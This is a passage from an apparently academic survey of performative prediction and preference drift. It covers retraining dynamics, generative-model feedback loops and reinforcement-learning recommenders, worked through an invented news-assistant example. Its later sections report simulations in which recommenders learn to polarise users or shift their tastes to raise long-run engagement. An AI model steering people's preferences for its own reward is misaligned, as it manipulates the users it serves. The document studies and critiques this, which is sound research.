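In practice, a company sees only a sample of people rather than the whole distribution, and each new model release takes resources. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared releasing an update after every data point with collecting many points between releases. Both approaches reach the stable point when ε is below the threshold. In their experiments, frequent releases generally did better when people reacted weakly, and rarer releases did better when people reacted strongly. A company can also train on its old data. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative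 Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) fitted each new model to datasets from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. They proved that this method converges for a broader class of problems and can converge faster than any guarantee possible for standard retraining.

### The news assistant retrains

Suppose the news assistant now serves many readers and shows them all the same share of sensational items. In this literature θ stands for the model, so here θ is the share shown, and z is a reader's ideal share. The loss is the squared gap between them, (z − θ)². Suppose also, with invented numbers, that readers who see no sensational items want a share of 0.2 on average, and that readers who keep seeing a share of θ come to want 0.2 + 0.5θ on average.

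Under squared loss, the best single prediction is the average, so each retraining sets the feed to the average ideal that the last feed produced. Starting from 0, the share goes to 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and tends to 0.4. In the theorem, γ and β are both 2 for squared loss, so the threshold is 1. If exposure moves everyone's ideal by the same amount, ε is 0.5, and the distance from 0.4 should at least halve in each round. Here it halves exactly, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

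At a share of 0.4, the average reader gets exactly what she wants, and refitting on fresh data would change nothing. But the assistant has doubled the share readers want, which was 0.2 before it began.

Suppose that exposure also makes readers more alike, so that the variance of their ideals is 0.09(1 − θ). This raises ε, which has no finite bound as θ approaches 1, because the spread of ideals shrinks faster and faster there. The theorem therefore no longer covers the whole range of shares. The path of retraining stays the same, however, since under squared loss the best fit depends only on the average. The performative risk is the variance plus the squared distance between the feed and the average ideal:

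$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = 0.09(1 - \theta) + (0.2 - 0.5\theta)^2$$

Its slope is −0.29 + 0.5θ, which is zero at θ = 0.58.

| Share shown | Average ideal afterwards | Variance afterwards | Loss on the readers it produces | Loss on readers before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.0900 | 0.1300 | 0.1300 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0720 | 0.0820 | 0.0900 |
| 0.40 (stable point) | 0.40 | 0.0540 | 0.0540 | 0.1300 |
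| 0.58 (performative optimum) | 0.49 | 0.0378 | 0.0459 | 0.2344 |

At the performative optimum, the feed contains more scandal than readers want even after it has changed them, 0.58 against an average ideal of 0.49. More scandal makes readers more predictable, and up to 0.58 this gain outweighs the growing mismatch between the feed and their ideals. If the variance were constant, the gain would disappear and both solutions would be 0.4.

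The performative optimum is also unstable. If the company deployed 0.58 and then resumed ordinary retraining, the share would fall to 0.49, then 0.445, and return towards 0.4.

In this example, readers' ideals depend only on the current feed, so if the assistant removed all sensational items, the average would immediately return to 0.2. The basic framework likewise assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the framework as a special case of a Markov decision process in which each action is a choice of model. A version with memory, in which the next distribution depends on the current one as well as on the model, is closer to the general case. Modeling tastes that take months to form and longer to fade would require that version.

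### Learning and steering

A company can lower its performative risk in two ways. To separate them, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner take some model φ as the one now in use and split the performative risk of another model θ into two terms:

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big]$$

The first term is the loss of θ on people as they are now, and lowering it is learning. The term in brackets is the change in loss caused by people's reaction to θ. It is negative when the reaction makes the model look better, and lowering the loss this way is steering.

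Suppose the assistant has settled at 0.4 and the company moves it to 0.58. The loss on current readers rises from 0.054 to 0.0864, so the change is a mistake if judged as learning. Steering then lowers the loss by 0.0405, to 0.0459.

Retraining also benefits from steering, although it does not optimize for it. Suppose the starting point is the empty feed. For readers as they were then, a share of 0.4 has a loss of 0.13, the same as an empty feed, because both are 0.2 away from what those readers wanted on average. The measured loss at the stable point is 0.054, so the whole improvement from 0.13 is due to steering. An engineer who took the 0.4 feed as the starting point would find no steering, since nothing changes if the assistant stays where it is. The split depends on which starting point φ one chooses, and the formula holds for every choice.

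To reach 0.58 deliberately, the company would have to learn how readers respond to shares it has never shown. It could try small variations and measure the results, but this finds only the nearest low point, which may not be the lowest, because the performative risk can have several low points even when the ordinary loss has one. After deploying one model, the company can also calculate how any other model would score on the people it now observes. If the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit, the other model's performative risk differs from that score by at most Lε times the distance between the two models. The company can therefore discard some bad models without releasing them.

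A third option is to use past predictions and outcomes to estimate how people respond to predictions. That may fail if the old model always made the same prediction for the same kind of person, because the effect of the prediction then can't be separated from the effect of the person's characteristics. Randomising some predictions solves this problem. For the news assistant, this would mean giving similar readers different amounts of scandal coverage and observing what they come to like.

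How much a company can gain from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define performative power to measure this. Let z_i be the data of person i as things stand, and let z_i(f) be what that person's data would be if the company took action f. Then

$$\text{Performative power} = \sup_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}(z_i, z_i(f))\big]$$

Performative power is the distance averaged over all n people, for the action that makes this average largest. If the news assistant starts with an empty feed, its most powerful action is to show only sensational items, which raises the average ideal from 0.2 to 0.7. If no reader's ideal falls, the assistant's performative power is 0.5.

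Performative power limits the gains from steering. If a company fits a model to current conditions by ordinary learning, the model's performative risk exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times the company's performative power. A company with no performative power can only adapt to people as they are, like a small trader who has to accept the market price. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report, a monopoly has the most performative power and personalised predictions increase it, while two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have none. People in this economic model adapt only as far as it benefits them, so it is doubtful that competition would protect a reader whose taste drifts without her choosing it.

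The definition does not specify what z contains. If z records clicks, a company has performative power whenever it can change what people click on, for instance by moving an item to the top of the page. Whether the company can also change what people want has to be measured separately.

### Worst cases that move with the model

In 2026 several papers combined performative prediction with robust optimisation. A company that retrains on a limited sample is unsure of the current distribution, and it also changes that distribution with each release. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, deal with both by minimising the worst-case average loss over an ambiguity set that depends on the model:

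$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in B(\theta)}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

The ambiguity set B(θ) contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the data observed after deploying θ, and that distance may also vary with θ. Luo and Mehrotra's decision-dependent ambiguity sets have the same form. Solving the problem as written requires anticipating how the set will change with each candidate θ, and the solution is a robust performative optimum. Wang and colleagues instead seek a robust stable point, a model that is the best choice against the ambiguity set that results from deploying it. They compare seven works, including their own, of which four target the optimum and three a stable point.

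Their method replaces the fixed distance with a penalty λ, which may also vary with the model. For each observed person, the algorithm finds the altered data point with the highest loss after subtracting λ times its squared distance from the real one. It then refits the model to the altered points, deploys it and collects new data. The process converges if (εa + b)/γ is below 1. The term εa/γ has the same form as the ratio in the earlier theorem. The extra term b arises because the altered points also move when the model changes, so the guarantee can fail even if people do not react at all. The proof also requires a large λ unless the loss has a suitable shape, and a large λ means a small ambiguity set, so the guarantee mostly covers models that are only mildly cautious.

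For the news assistant, this kind of caution changes neither the stable point, 0.4, nor the performative optimum, 0.58. With squared loss and a constant λ of 5, the worst-case version multiplies every loss by 1.25, if one ignores the limits of 0 and 1 on the shares. The ambiguity set protects the assistant against misjudging what readers currently want, but such errors don't cause the drift from 0.2 to 0.4.

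Wang and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of loan applicants. In the simulation, applicants could change three features, such as their number of open credit lines, in response to the classifier. The robust version was more accurate than ordinary retraining whenever applicants reacted, but less accurate when none did. After deployment, the robust classifier's accuracy rose as applicants became more responsive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier pushing applicants into a pattern that is easier to separate, which would make the improvement a case of steering. But every applicant's features shift by the same amount in this simulation, which leaves the two groups as far apart as before. The gain may depend more on where the shift places applicants relative to the classifier's cut-off.

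Worst cases also matter when a company tries a model on some people before releasing it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a job centre in Bavaria that predicts who will stay unemployed and sends those people to training. If the training works, the predictions change the outcomes on which the centre will fit its next model, and Germany's employment service wants to know how well that model would work nationwide. In the worst case, people in the trial change in ways that confirm the predictions, while the wider population changes in ways that defeat them. Rodemann and colleagues represent the trial group's reaction as a minimum of the loss over nearby distributions, and the wider population's as a maximum, as in robust optimisation. Their bounds, which they illustrate with German labour records from 1975 to 2017, show that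 the more people the centre sends to training, the less it can guarantee about everyone else from its data. A news company that tested a feed on a few thousand readers would have the same problem, because those readers would get used to the feed during the test.

A decision can also change which decisions are allowed. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, study problems with a requirement that must hold with high probability, where the decision affects that probability. Let C(x) be the set of decisions that meet the requirement when people have adapted to decision x, and let f be the cost to be minimised. A performative solution x* satisfies

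$$x^{*} \in \arg\min_{y \in C(x^{*})} f(y)$$

Such a solution is the best decision among those permitted by the conditions it creates. Zhu and Han derive its existence from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to cases where each x leads to a set of equally good responses. Kakutani's theorem requires each of those sets to be convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its members. Their proof does not establish convexity, although convexity holds automatically if there is always a single best response. Their convergence result assumes a single best response and works like the theorem on retraining. If a change in x moves the best response by less than the change itself, repeated adjustment leads to a unique solution.

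The method needs no model of how people react. In each round it draws a sample of cases under the current decision and picks the best decision that meets the requirement in every case. For a single decision variable, 44 cases are enough to be 99 per cent sure that the new decision fails to meet the requirement at most 10 per cent of the time. This assurance applies to people as they were when the sample was drawn, before they adapt to the new decision.

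Suppose the news company earns more from sensational items and wants the highest share of them that nine readers in ten will tolerate. That limit is 0.2 before any exposure and 0.2 + 0.5x after readers have got used to a share of x. The company sets the share at 0.2, finds that the limit has risen to 0.3, raises the share to 0.3, and continues towards 0.4. A planner who accounted in advance for how readers would adapt to each feed would also choose 0.4. At least nine readers in ten find the feed tolerable at every step, but the final share is twice the initial limit.

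## The case for treating preferences as one more quantity that decisions move

In the examples so far, the reader's taste has followed a rule. For instance, a reader who has long been shown a share θ of sensational items comes to want a share of 0.2 + 0.5θ. Some modellers hold that such a rule is all they need. If preferences respond to exposure in regular ways, modellers can treat them as part of the state, like the water level in a reservoir, and use the usual tools to work out where the system and its users end up.

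The best argument for this view is that rival views also require an account of how preferences change. Without one, nobody can work out what a system would gain by changing a reader's preferences over many steps, or how far it has moved her from the course she would otherwise have taken. Ignoring the effect of decisions on preferences also leads to worse results, as Rahimian and Mehrotra's pricing tests showed.

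### A generator and its users

Wei and colleagues work this out for a company that trains a generative model on the model's own output, after users have picked what they like. Let p_t(x) be the share of item x in the output in round t. Each item has a list of features φ(x), scaled to length 1, and the users' taste is a list of weights w_t on those features. The reward r_t(x) is the sum of each feature times its weight, and lies between −1 and 1.

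In each round, users see K items and keep one. The chance of keeping x is proportional to e^{τr_t(x)}, where τ measures how sharply users discriminate. The company mixes the kept items with outside reference data, such as articles written by people, and retrains:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\, p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

Here η is the fraction of the training data that comes from the model, and H_t(x) is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower the share of x. When K is large, H_t(x) is e^{τr_t(x)} divided by its average over the model's output. Tastes then move towards the average features φ̄ of the new output, at a rate ρ:

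$$w_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,w_t + \rho\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$$

Suppose a news generator produces sensational items, with features (1, 0), and sober ones, with features (0, 1). It starts with equal shares of each and uses no reference data. Its users slightly prefer sensational items, with w = (0.55, 0.45). Let τ be 5, ρ be 0.1 and K be large. In the first round, the odds of a sensational item are multiplied by e^{0.5}, about 1.65.

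| Round | Sensational share of output | Users' lean (first weight minus second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.35 |

If users had leaned the other way at the start, the output would have become 99 per cent sober. The output also reaches that extreme well before the users' taste does.

An equilibrium is a pair of model and taste that another round doesn't change. Without reference data, users' choices leave the model's output unchanged only if all the items in it have the same reward, because otherwise the better-liked items become more common. A model that produces a single item meets this condition, and users who see nothing else develop a taste that matches its features exactly. Every item therefore has its own equilibrium. An even split with w = (0.5, 0.5) is also an equilibrium, but the slightest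 imbalance moves the system away from it.

Wei and colleagues prove that an item locks in if it starts with a large enough advantage. Let g be the smallest margin by which the item's reward beats any other's when taste matches the item exactly. The starting taste must lie within g/4 of the item's features, which keeps the item ahead of every rival by at least g/2. Each round of choices then shrinks the rivals' share, and the new output pulls taste closer to the item, which preserves the margin. The rivals' initial share must also be below 1/2, below g/8 and below a limit that depends on τ and K. In the news example g is 1, so the theorem covers only an item that already makes up more than 87.5 per cent of the output. Wei and colleagues summarise their result much more broadly, saying that even a slightly preferred item eventually dominates. The example does behave that way from an even split.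 If two items have identical features, users cannot tell them apart and neither locks in alone.

Enough reference data changes the outcome. There is then one equilibrium, which the system approaches from any start, provided that

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2 + e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

L_p limits how much users' choices can magnify a difference in output, and L_w does the same for a difference in taste. The proof is a contraction argument, like the one for retraining. The limits are so loose that at τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, the proof requires η to be below about one part in ten billion. Even for users who choose almost at random, η could not exceed 1/6.

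The exact threshold in the news example is far less strict. If the reference data are half sensational and half sober, the system has a single equilibrium whenever η is at most 1/(1 + τ/2). At τ = 5 this limit is about 0.29, so reference data must make up at least 71 per cent of the training set. If they make up only half, the generator settles at 73 or 27 per cent sensational, depending on which way users leaned at first.

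A single equilibrium leaves no trace of the users' original tastes, though it may sound like the safer result. At equilibrium w equals φ̄, so users want, on average, what the model shows them, and the company determines that by choosing the reference data. Readers who had wanted almost no scandal would end up with the same even taste as readers who had wanted little else. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also use its choice of reference data to filter out content.

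### What the simulations found

The experiments used real generative models and simulated users. In the main experiment, an image generator produced 10,000 pictures per round from ten classes, the choice formula selected 5,000, and the model trained on a set of 5,000 for 1,000 steps. When the simulated users initially liked only aeroplanes and the training data contained no real pictures, aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent of the output to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When the users initially liked cats, the output shifted towards cats instead. With half the data real, aeroplanes levelled off at around 50 per cent, and with 90 per cent real, the classes stayed close to equal whichever taste the users started with. A second image generator collapsed more slowly, reaching 58 to 59 per cent aeroplanes after ten rounds in each of three runs. By round ten, sports stories made up over 90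 per cent of the output from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

These runs support the claims about the models better than the claims about people. At the main setting of ρ = 0.01, the starting taste still has a weight of 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, after 20 rounds. The users who drove the collapse into aeroplanes had wanted aeroplanes from the start, and a fixed taste would have had much the same effect. In the runs with 90 per cent real data, the two outputs grew alike, but one set of users must still have wanted mostly aeroplanes and the other mostly cats. A run with ρ = 0.3 shows more of the interaction. Taste at first spread out towards the balanced output, which weakened the selection, until the growing number of aeroplanes pulled taste back.

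Wei and colleagues also show how to choose the cheapest reference data that keeps certain classes above a minimum share. The reference data must supply that minimum even if users keep nothing from the class. For a minimum of 8 per cent and η = 0.67, the class must make up 0.08/0.33, or about 24 per cent, of the reference data. The guarantee holds in every round, whether or not the system reaches an equilibrium. In the image test, all four protected classes stayed above 8 per cent, and the reference data cost about a third less than an evenly mixed set that also met the target. In the GPT-2 test, world news reached 14 per cent against a target of 15 because the model did not reproduce its training mix accurately.

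These results assume one shared taste that the modeller can observe exactly. Under a different rule for how taste moves, the single-item equilibria would remain as long as users stop changing once their taste matches what they see, but the modeller would have to work out the thresholds again.

### Earlier models of drifting taste

Researchers had already found similar behaviour in recommender systems, which choose items from a catalogue instead of generating them. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi and colleagues, 2018) models a user whose opinion, between −1 and 1, is pulled by recommendations and by her original view. Early clicks made by chance can decide which side the recommender favours. If recommendations weigh as much as the original view, and 5 per cent of them go against the favoured side, people who started with the same opinion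 but whose recommenders favour opposite sides end up 0.9 apart on average.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang and colleagues, 2019) treats a user's interest as a dynamical system and finds conditions under which that interest becomes extreme. Random exploration and a large pool of candidate items slow this down, according to a summary in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020). *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) objects that the 2019 paper ignores how real systems choose items and generalise from one item to similar ones.

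In the model that Kalimeris and colleagues propose, a user likes an item slightly more than the system predicts if the predicted score is positive, and slightly less if it is negative. After the system corrects its estimate, the user's taste is again slightly stronger than the estimate. The prediction is right only when the score is zero, so the only fixed point is a user with no leanings. From any other start, the estimated tastes grow stronger at every step. Tastes can come to rest in Wei and colleagues' model because it limits the length of w. Kalimeris and colleagues also report an experiment on a large video recommender at Facebook, in which showing users less potentially objectionable content raised engagement by up to 2 per cent, but the change in engagement isn't evidence of whether tastes had drifted.

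*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) studies biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they already agree with and away from content they dislike. Hazla and colleagues had already shown that, in such a model, a population polarises almost surely, even without personalisation, when everyone sees the same randomly chosen items.

Actual users may be less pliable. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West try to explain why automated audits that blindly follow recommendations drift towards partisan and conspiratorial material, when records of real users suggest that they mostly reach such material by other routes, such as other websites. They argue that people choose what is useful to them, and that a recommender that learns from those choices can end up showing extreme content less.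 A rule for how preferences move would miss this effect if it were fitted to a user who accepts every recommendation.

### Users who notice and push back

Some models from 2025 let users respond to the influence. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), by Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, a user starts with an innate opinion x₀, and the platform keeps recommending content at position u. Her next opinion depends on whether she clicks:

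$$x_k = \begin{cases} a x_0 + b x_{k-1} + (1-a-b)\,u & \text{if she clicks} \\[4pt] \dfrac{a x_0 + b x_{k-1}}{a+b} & \text{if she does not} \end{cases}$$

Suppose she is firmly against a proposal, at −1, and the platform shows her only articles in favour, at +1. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, clicking on everything takes her to 0.25, mildly in favour. If she clicks less and less until she stops, she returns to −1. If she cuts back only when she notices she has moved too far, she can keep using the platform and stay within a chosen distance of her original view.

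Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds friends to the model and makes clicking probabilistic. A user who lowers her click rate after each large drift will eventually stop clicking if both the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her own. The platform can still influence her opinion through friends who keep clicking. Whether clicking less is worthwhile depends on how much she values her original opinion compared with the pleasure of reading.

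These models assume that the user's opinion returns to x₀, based on psychological work on people returning to a baseline after temporary changes. Her utility also includes a penalty for ending up far from x₀, so her original opinion is the standard by definition and never changes. A user whose taste had settled somewhere new would have no such anchor and might see no reason to resist.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose considered judgement decides whether she opens an item, but whose impulses decide how long she stays. The algorithm maximises time spent. Suppose a scandal story holds her for ten minutes and a story she values more holds her for four. To make scandal the worse choice for the algorithm, she has to open fewer than four in ten of the scandal stories it offers, giving up some enjoyment each time she refuses.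 This benefits her only if she looks far enough ahead. Users who don't end up serving the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look. The model holds the user's interests fixed within a session, so it describes users correcting an algorithm rather than changing their minds.

### One fixed utility under changing tastes

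A preference, unlike a water level, is also the standard for judging the result, which is a serious difficulty for this approach. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) offers an answer from economics. It proposes that tastes are stable over time and similar between people, and that apparent changes in taste are changes in skill, experience or cost.

Their leading case is good music, which people tend to like more as they hear more of it. On their account, people do not value hours of listening in themselves. They value appreciation, M, which they produce from time t and a stock of musical experience S:

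$$U = U(M, Z), \qquad M = M(t, S), \qquad S = h(\text{past } M,\ E)$$

Z stands for everything else the person enjoys and E for education. Past listening raises S, the person's capacity to appreciate music, so an hour of listening yields more appreciation than it used to. The person therefore consumes more of it, while the utility function U stays the same.

Heroin works in the opposite direction. The person values euphoria, but past euphoria lowers the stock of what Stigler and Becker call euphoric capital, so each dose produces less of it. If the person is unwilling to give up much euphoria as it becomes more expensive, they use more heroin even though they experience less euphoria.

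The news reader's growing appetite for scandal could be either kind of case. Suppose she used to read ten sensational items a day, getting one unit of entertainment from each, and now reads 15. If practice has doubled the yield, because she now knows all the people involved, she gets 30 units. If she has built up a tolerance that halves the yield, she gets 7.5. In both cases, exposure has changed her stock of experience but not her utility function, and a unit of entertainment means the same to her as before. If this is right, the standard models apply unchanged, and the reader's ideal share is no different in principle from a delivery firm's travel times.

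Callahan (2001), in an article also titled *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, complains that Stigler and Becker have defined changes of taste out of existence. If he liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla now, they can always call the difference "consumption capital". The objection applies to any model in which a person's utility u(x, w) depends on a taste w that history has shaped. Renaming w "experience" makes u a fixed function of the item and the person's experience. Every predicted choice stays the same, so no record of choices can refute the redescription.

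In the generative model, the reward is already a fixed function of features and weights, so one could call the weights w "experience" and say that tastes never change. But once the news generator has locked in, every item earns the maximum reward of 1, while an even split earns 0.5. Under this supposedly deeper utility, the collapse that Wei and colleagues want to prevent is the best available outcome.

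### What would identify the deeper utility

Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. They offer one test, which is how consumption responds to price. The company could use something like a short wait before each sensational item opens as a small price. The reader should then read far fewer of these items if she has become practised, but only slightly fewer if she has built up a tolerance. This test distinguishes the two cases only if we assume that her utility is fixed, because a reader whose taste itself had changed could respond in either way.

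Measuring experience separately from choice would help more. The company could quiz the reader on the people in the stories, or ask how exciting she finds each item. Practice should raise both her knowledge and her excitement per item, while tolerance should lower her excitement. But her ratings would come from the person she is now, who may no longer mean the same thing by "exciting".

Evidence against a single fixed utility could come from people who restrict their own future choices. A far-sighted reader with stable tastes might read less scandal today to avoid becoming numb to it, but she would have no reason to pay for software that blocks it tomorrow, because she trusts her later self to choose well. People who do pay for such software seem to expect a conflict, like the one between judgement and impulse in Shirali's model. A defender of fixed utility could also explain this by adding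 the effort of resisting temptation to the utility function, but that would make the theory even harder to test.

The claim that tastes are similar between people also affects what researchers can infer. If everyone shared one utility function, researchers could randomise the feeds and attribute all later differences between readers to experience. But if each reader may have her own utility function, researchers can learn much less from other people about what she ultimately values.

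If nothing identifies the deeper utility, the equilibrium results can still forecast what people will choose. But they cannot show whether the system served those people well, so they may not be enough to set its objective. Practice and tolerance both predict 15 items a day, but the reader is better off if the cause is practice and probably worse off if it is tolerance.

A cautious designer could put every fixed utility that fits the evidence into the value set and judge each action by its worst case. In the earlier example, the assistant chose to habituate the reader rather than ask her questions because the total loss was lower, 0.13 compared with 0.15. If the set includes the possibility that habituation numbs her, which adds a loss of 0.10, the worst-case total for habituation rises to 0.23 and the assistant asks instead. This method requires a common unit for all the utilities in the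 set, and it leaves out the possibility that her standard has changed.

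## The case for treating influence as multi-step planning

In Wei and colleagues' model, users' tastes drift towards the generator's output, but the generator's training doesn't reward it for causing the drift. A system that plans over many steps can benefit from such a drift. On the planning view, this is the main danger, and a one-step model omits it.

### Ammann and Carroll on performative prediction

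Nora Ammann, in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, calls a change in someone's values illegitimate if that person had little ability to direct or correct it. She explains that AI systems could cause such changes through performative power, because a firm that can influence people can improve its predictions by changing the people it predicts. Predictable customers are also more profitable, so she expects the changes to make people more predictable. In her example, an AI assistant narrows her taste in food until she always asks for a burger and fries, which can happen without anyone intending it.

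Micah Carroll, lead author of *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replied in a comment that this framing can be misleading. Systems need not make people more predictable. A system might do better if someone's values kept changing, as long as they stayed in a region where almost any action earns a high reward. Carroll added that most current recommenders pick the item most likely to get a click now. Clickbait may get that click but leave the user harder to predict later.

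Whether a system benefits from making people predictable depends largely on its objective. A reader who never clicks is perfectly predictable, but a system rewarded for clicks gets no reward from her. It gets far more from a reader who clicks on seven items in ten, even if nobody can tell which seven. In performative prediction the loss is usually prediction error, so making people more predictable directly reduces the loss, as it did at the news assistant's performative optimum. Ammann accepted the point and said that the pressure towards predictability comes from prediction together with the economic setting in which firms use it. She found this only somewhat reassuring, because she thinks it would be extremely hard to keep AI systems out of that setting.

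Carroll also thinks the discussion doesn't clearly separate side effects from influence that the objective rewards. Training favours policies that produce rewarded influence because it improves the system's score, whereas a side effect happens whether or not it improves the score. Ammann had cited as evidence recommenders' tendency to push popular items and make people's viewing more alike. Carroll regards this mostly as a side effect, comparable to how television changed the way people take in information. He believes most people who worry about AI influence are worried about the rewarded kind.

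Performative power also directs attention to firms' motives. Carroll considers it a useful measure for policy and for preventing misuse, but he argues that even a wholly benevolent firm would face the problem. Nobody knows how to specify which changes to a person's values are legitimate, so the firm would write an objective that gets some of them wrong. A system that optimises this objective over many steps would find changes that score well but are illegitimate.

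Carroll's most technical reason is that performative prediction optimises only one step ahead. Even the performative optimum accounts for people's reaction to only a single deployment. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on its total reward over many steps, so its objective includes people's later reactions. Carroll calls it strictly more expressive, and Kehrenberg and colleagues' comparison with Markov decision processes also suggests this. Reinforcement learning still needs a rule for how people change, however. Carroll also expects developers to train most advanced AI on multi-step objectives, because a system that only imitates people cannot surpass them.

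Ammann largely agreed with him, but thought that whether influence counts as a side effect depends on where one draws the boundary around the optimiser. A recommender may optimise only for the next click while the company running it pursues long-run profit. She imagines an extreme case in which an economy depends so heavily on advanced AI that the economy as a whole steers people's values, although no single system does.

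### The person as part of the environment

A system does not need any concept of a preference in order to exploit one. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in state s. After each action it observes the reward and the next state s′, and moves the estimate towards

$$\text{reward} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

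Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's (it is unrelated to the γ in the theorem on retraining). A reward two steps away has weight γ², one three steps away has weight γ³, and so on. A higher γ therefore means a longer horizon. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. If γ is close to 1, an action with no immediate reward can still get a high estimate because it leads to states where later actions bring large rewards.

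For the news assistant, the state might be a record of the reader's recent clicks. After enough trials, the estimates will reflect that some weeks of scandal tend to come before heavy clicking. The reader's taste is part of what determines which state follows an action, as friction in the joints is for a robot.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) makes this explicit with a causal diagram. In its example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, so the diagram needs a hidden variable for each user's interests. Recommendations then affect reward by two routes.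 They lead to clicks, which produce reward, as the designers intended. They also influence the user's interests, which affect later clicks and rewards.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of the second route user tampering. In their account, a system can learn user tampering if changing the user's interests would raise the expected reward. It exploits user tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later interests.

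That comparison is close to a test for Carroll's distinction, but it could also flag systems that gain nothing by changing readers' tastes. A system with a one-step horizon still adapts to readers whose tastes have changed, so its policy could differ between the two worlds. To isolate rewarded influence, one would also have to check that the system gives up immediate reward to cause the change.

### What the simulations found

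Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation passes this stricter check. A recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. Drawing on field studies of polarisation, they assume that articles from the opposing side make a partisan user more inclined to click on her own side's articles, up to a limit of 75 per cent. They trained a Q-learning system on five types of user. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their leaning, then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise centrists, and mostly showed them what they already liked.

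A system that counts only the next click would never show a strongly left-wing user right-wing articles, even if doing so would lead to more clicks later. She clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones, so each right-wing article shown in place of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. Suppose that eight right-wing articles were enough to raise her click rate on left-wing articles to the 75 per cent limit. The system would lose 2.4 expected clicks while showing them, then gain an extra 0.35 from each later left-wing article, so it would recover the loss after seven articles.

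However, a simple alternative policy did about as well by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to whichever source had earned the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more concerning, because the system learned to polarise users each time they retrained it, even though it had little to gain. One could also conclude that a company would lose little by ruling out policies that polarise users. The comparison is imperfect, because random recommendations include some from the opposing side and so also polarise users a little.

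Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a recommender trained on immediate engagement with one trained on long-run engagement. Their simulated users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the recommender to satisfy. In some regions of taste, users also choose less randomly, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues then scored both systems by three sets of preferences, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs:

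| Preferences used to judge the items chosen | Trained on immediate engagement | Trained on long-run engagement |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those she would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon system looks better by the usual measure and much worse by the other two. Judged by users' initial tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The short-horizon system shifted users in the same direction, though less strongly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the set-up so that the long-horizon system would act on its incentive. The result therefore shows that planning can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would with real people. Carroll later objected that systems need not make people more predictable, but in this simulation the system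 does better when users are more predictable.

A designer has to estimate such effects in advance to plan around or guard against them. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated click histories to forecast how tastes would change under a recommender that nobody had yet deployed. The designer has to supply the network with a model of how users choose among items given their tastes. The network estimated that the long-horizon system would score 1.28 by users' initial preferences, but the true score was −0.08. Its estimates still ranked that system below one trained with a penalty for shifting users' preferences, but they understated the damage.

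### Why shortening the horizon may not be enough

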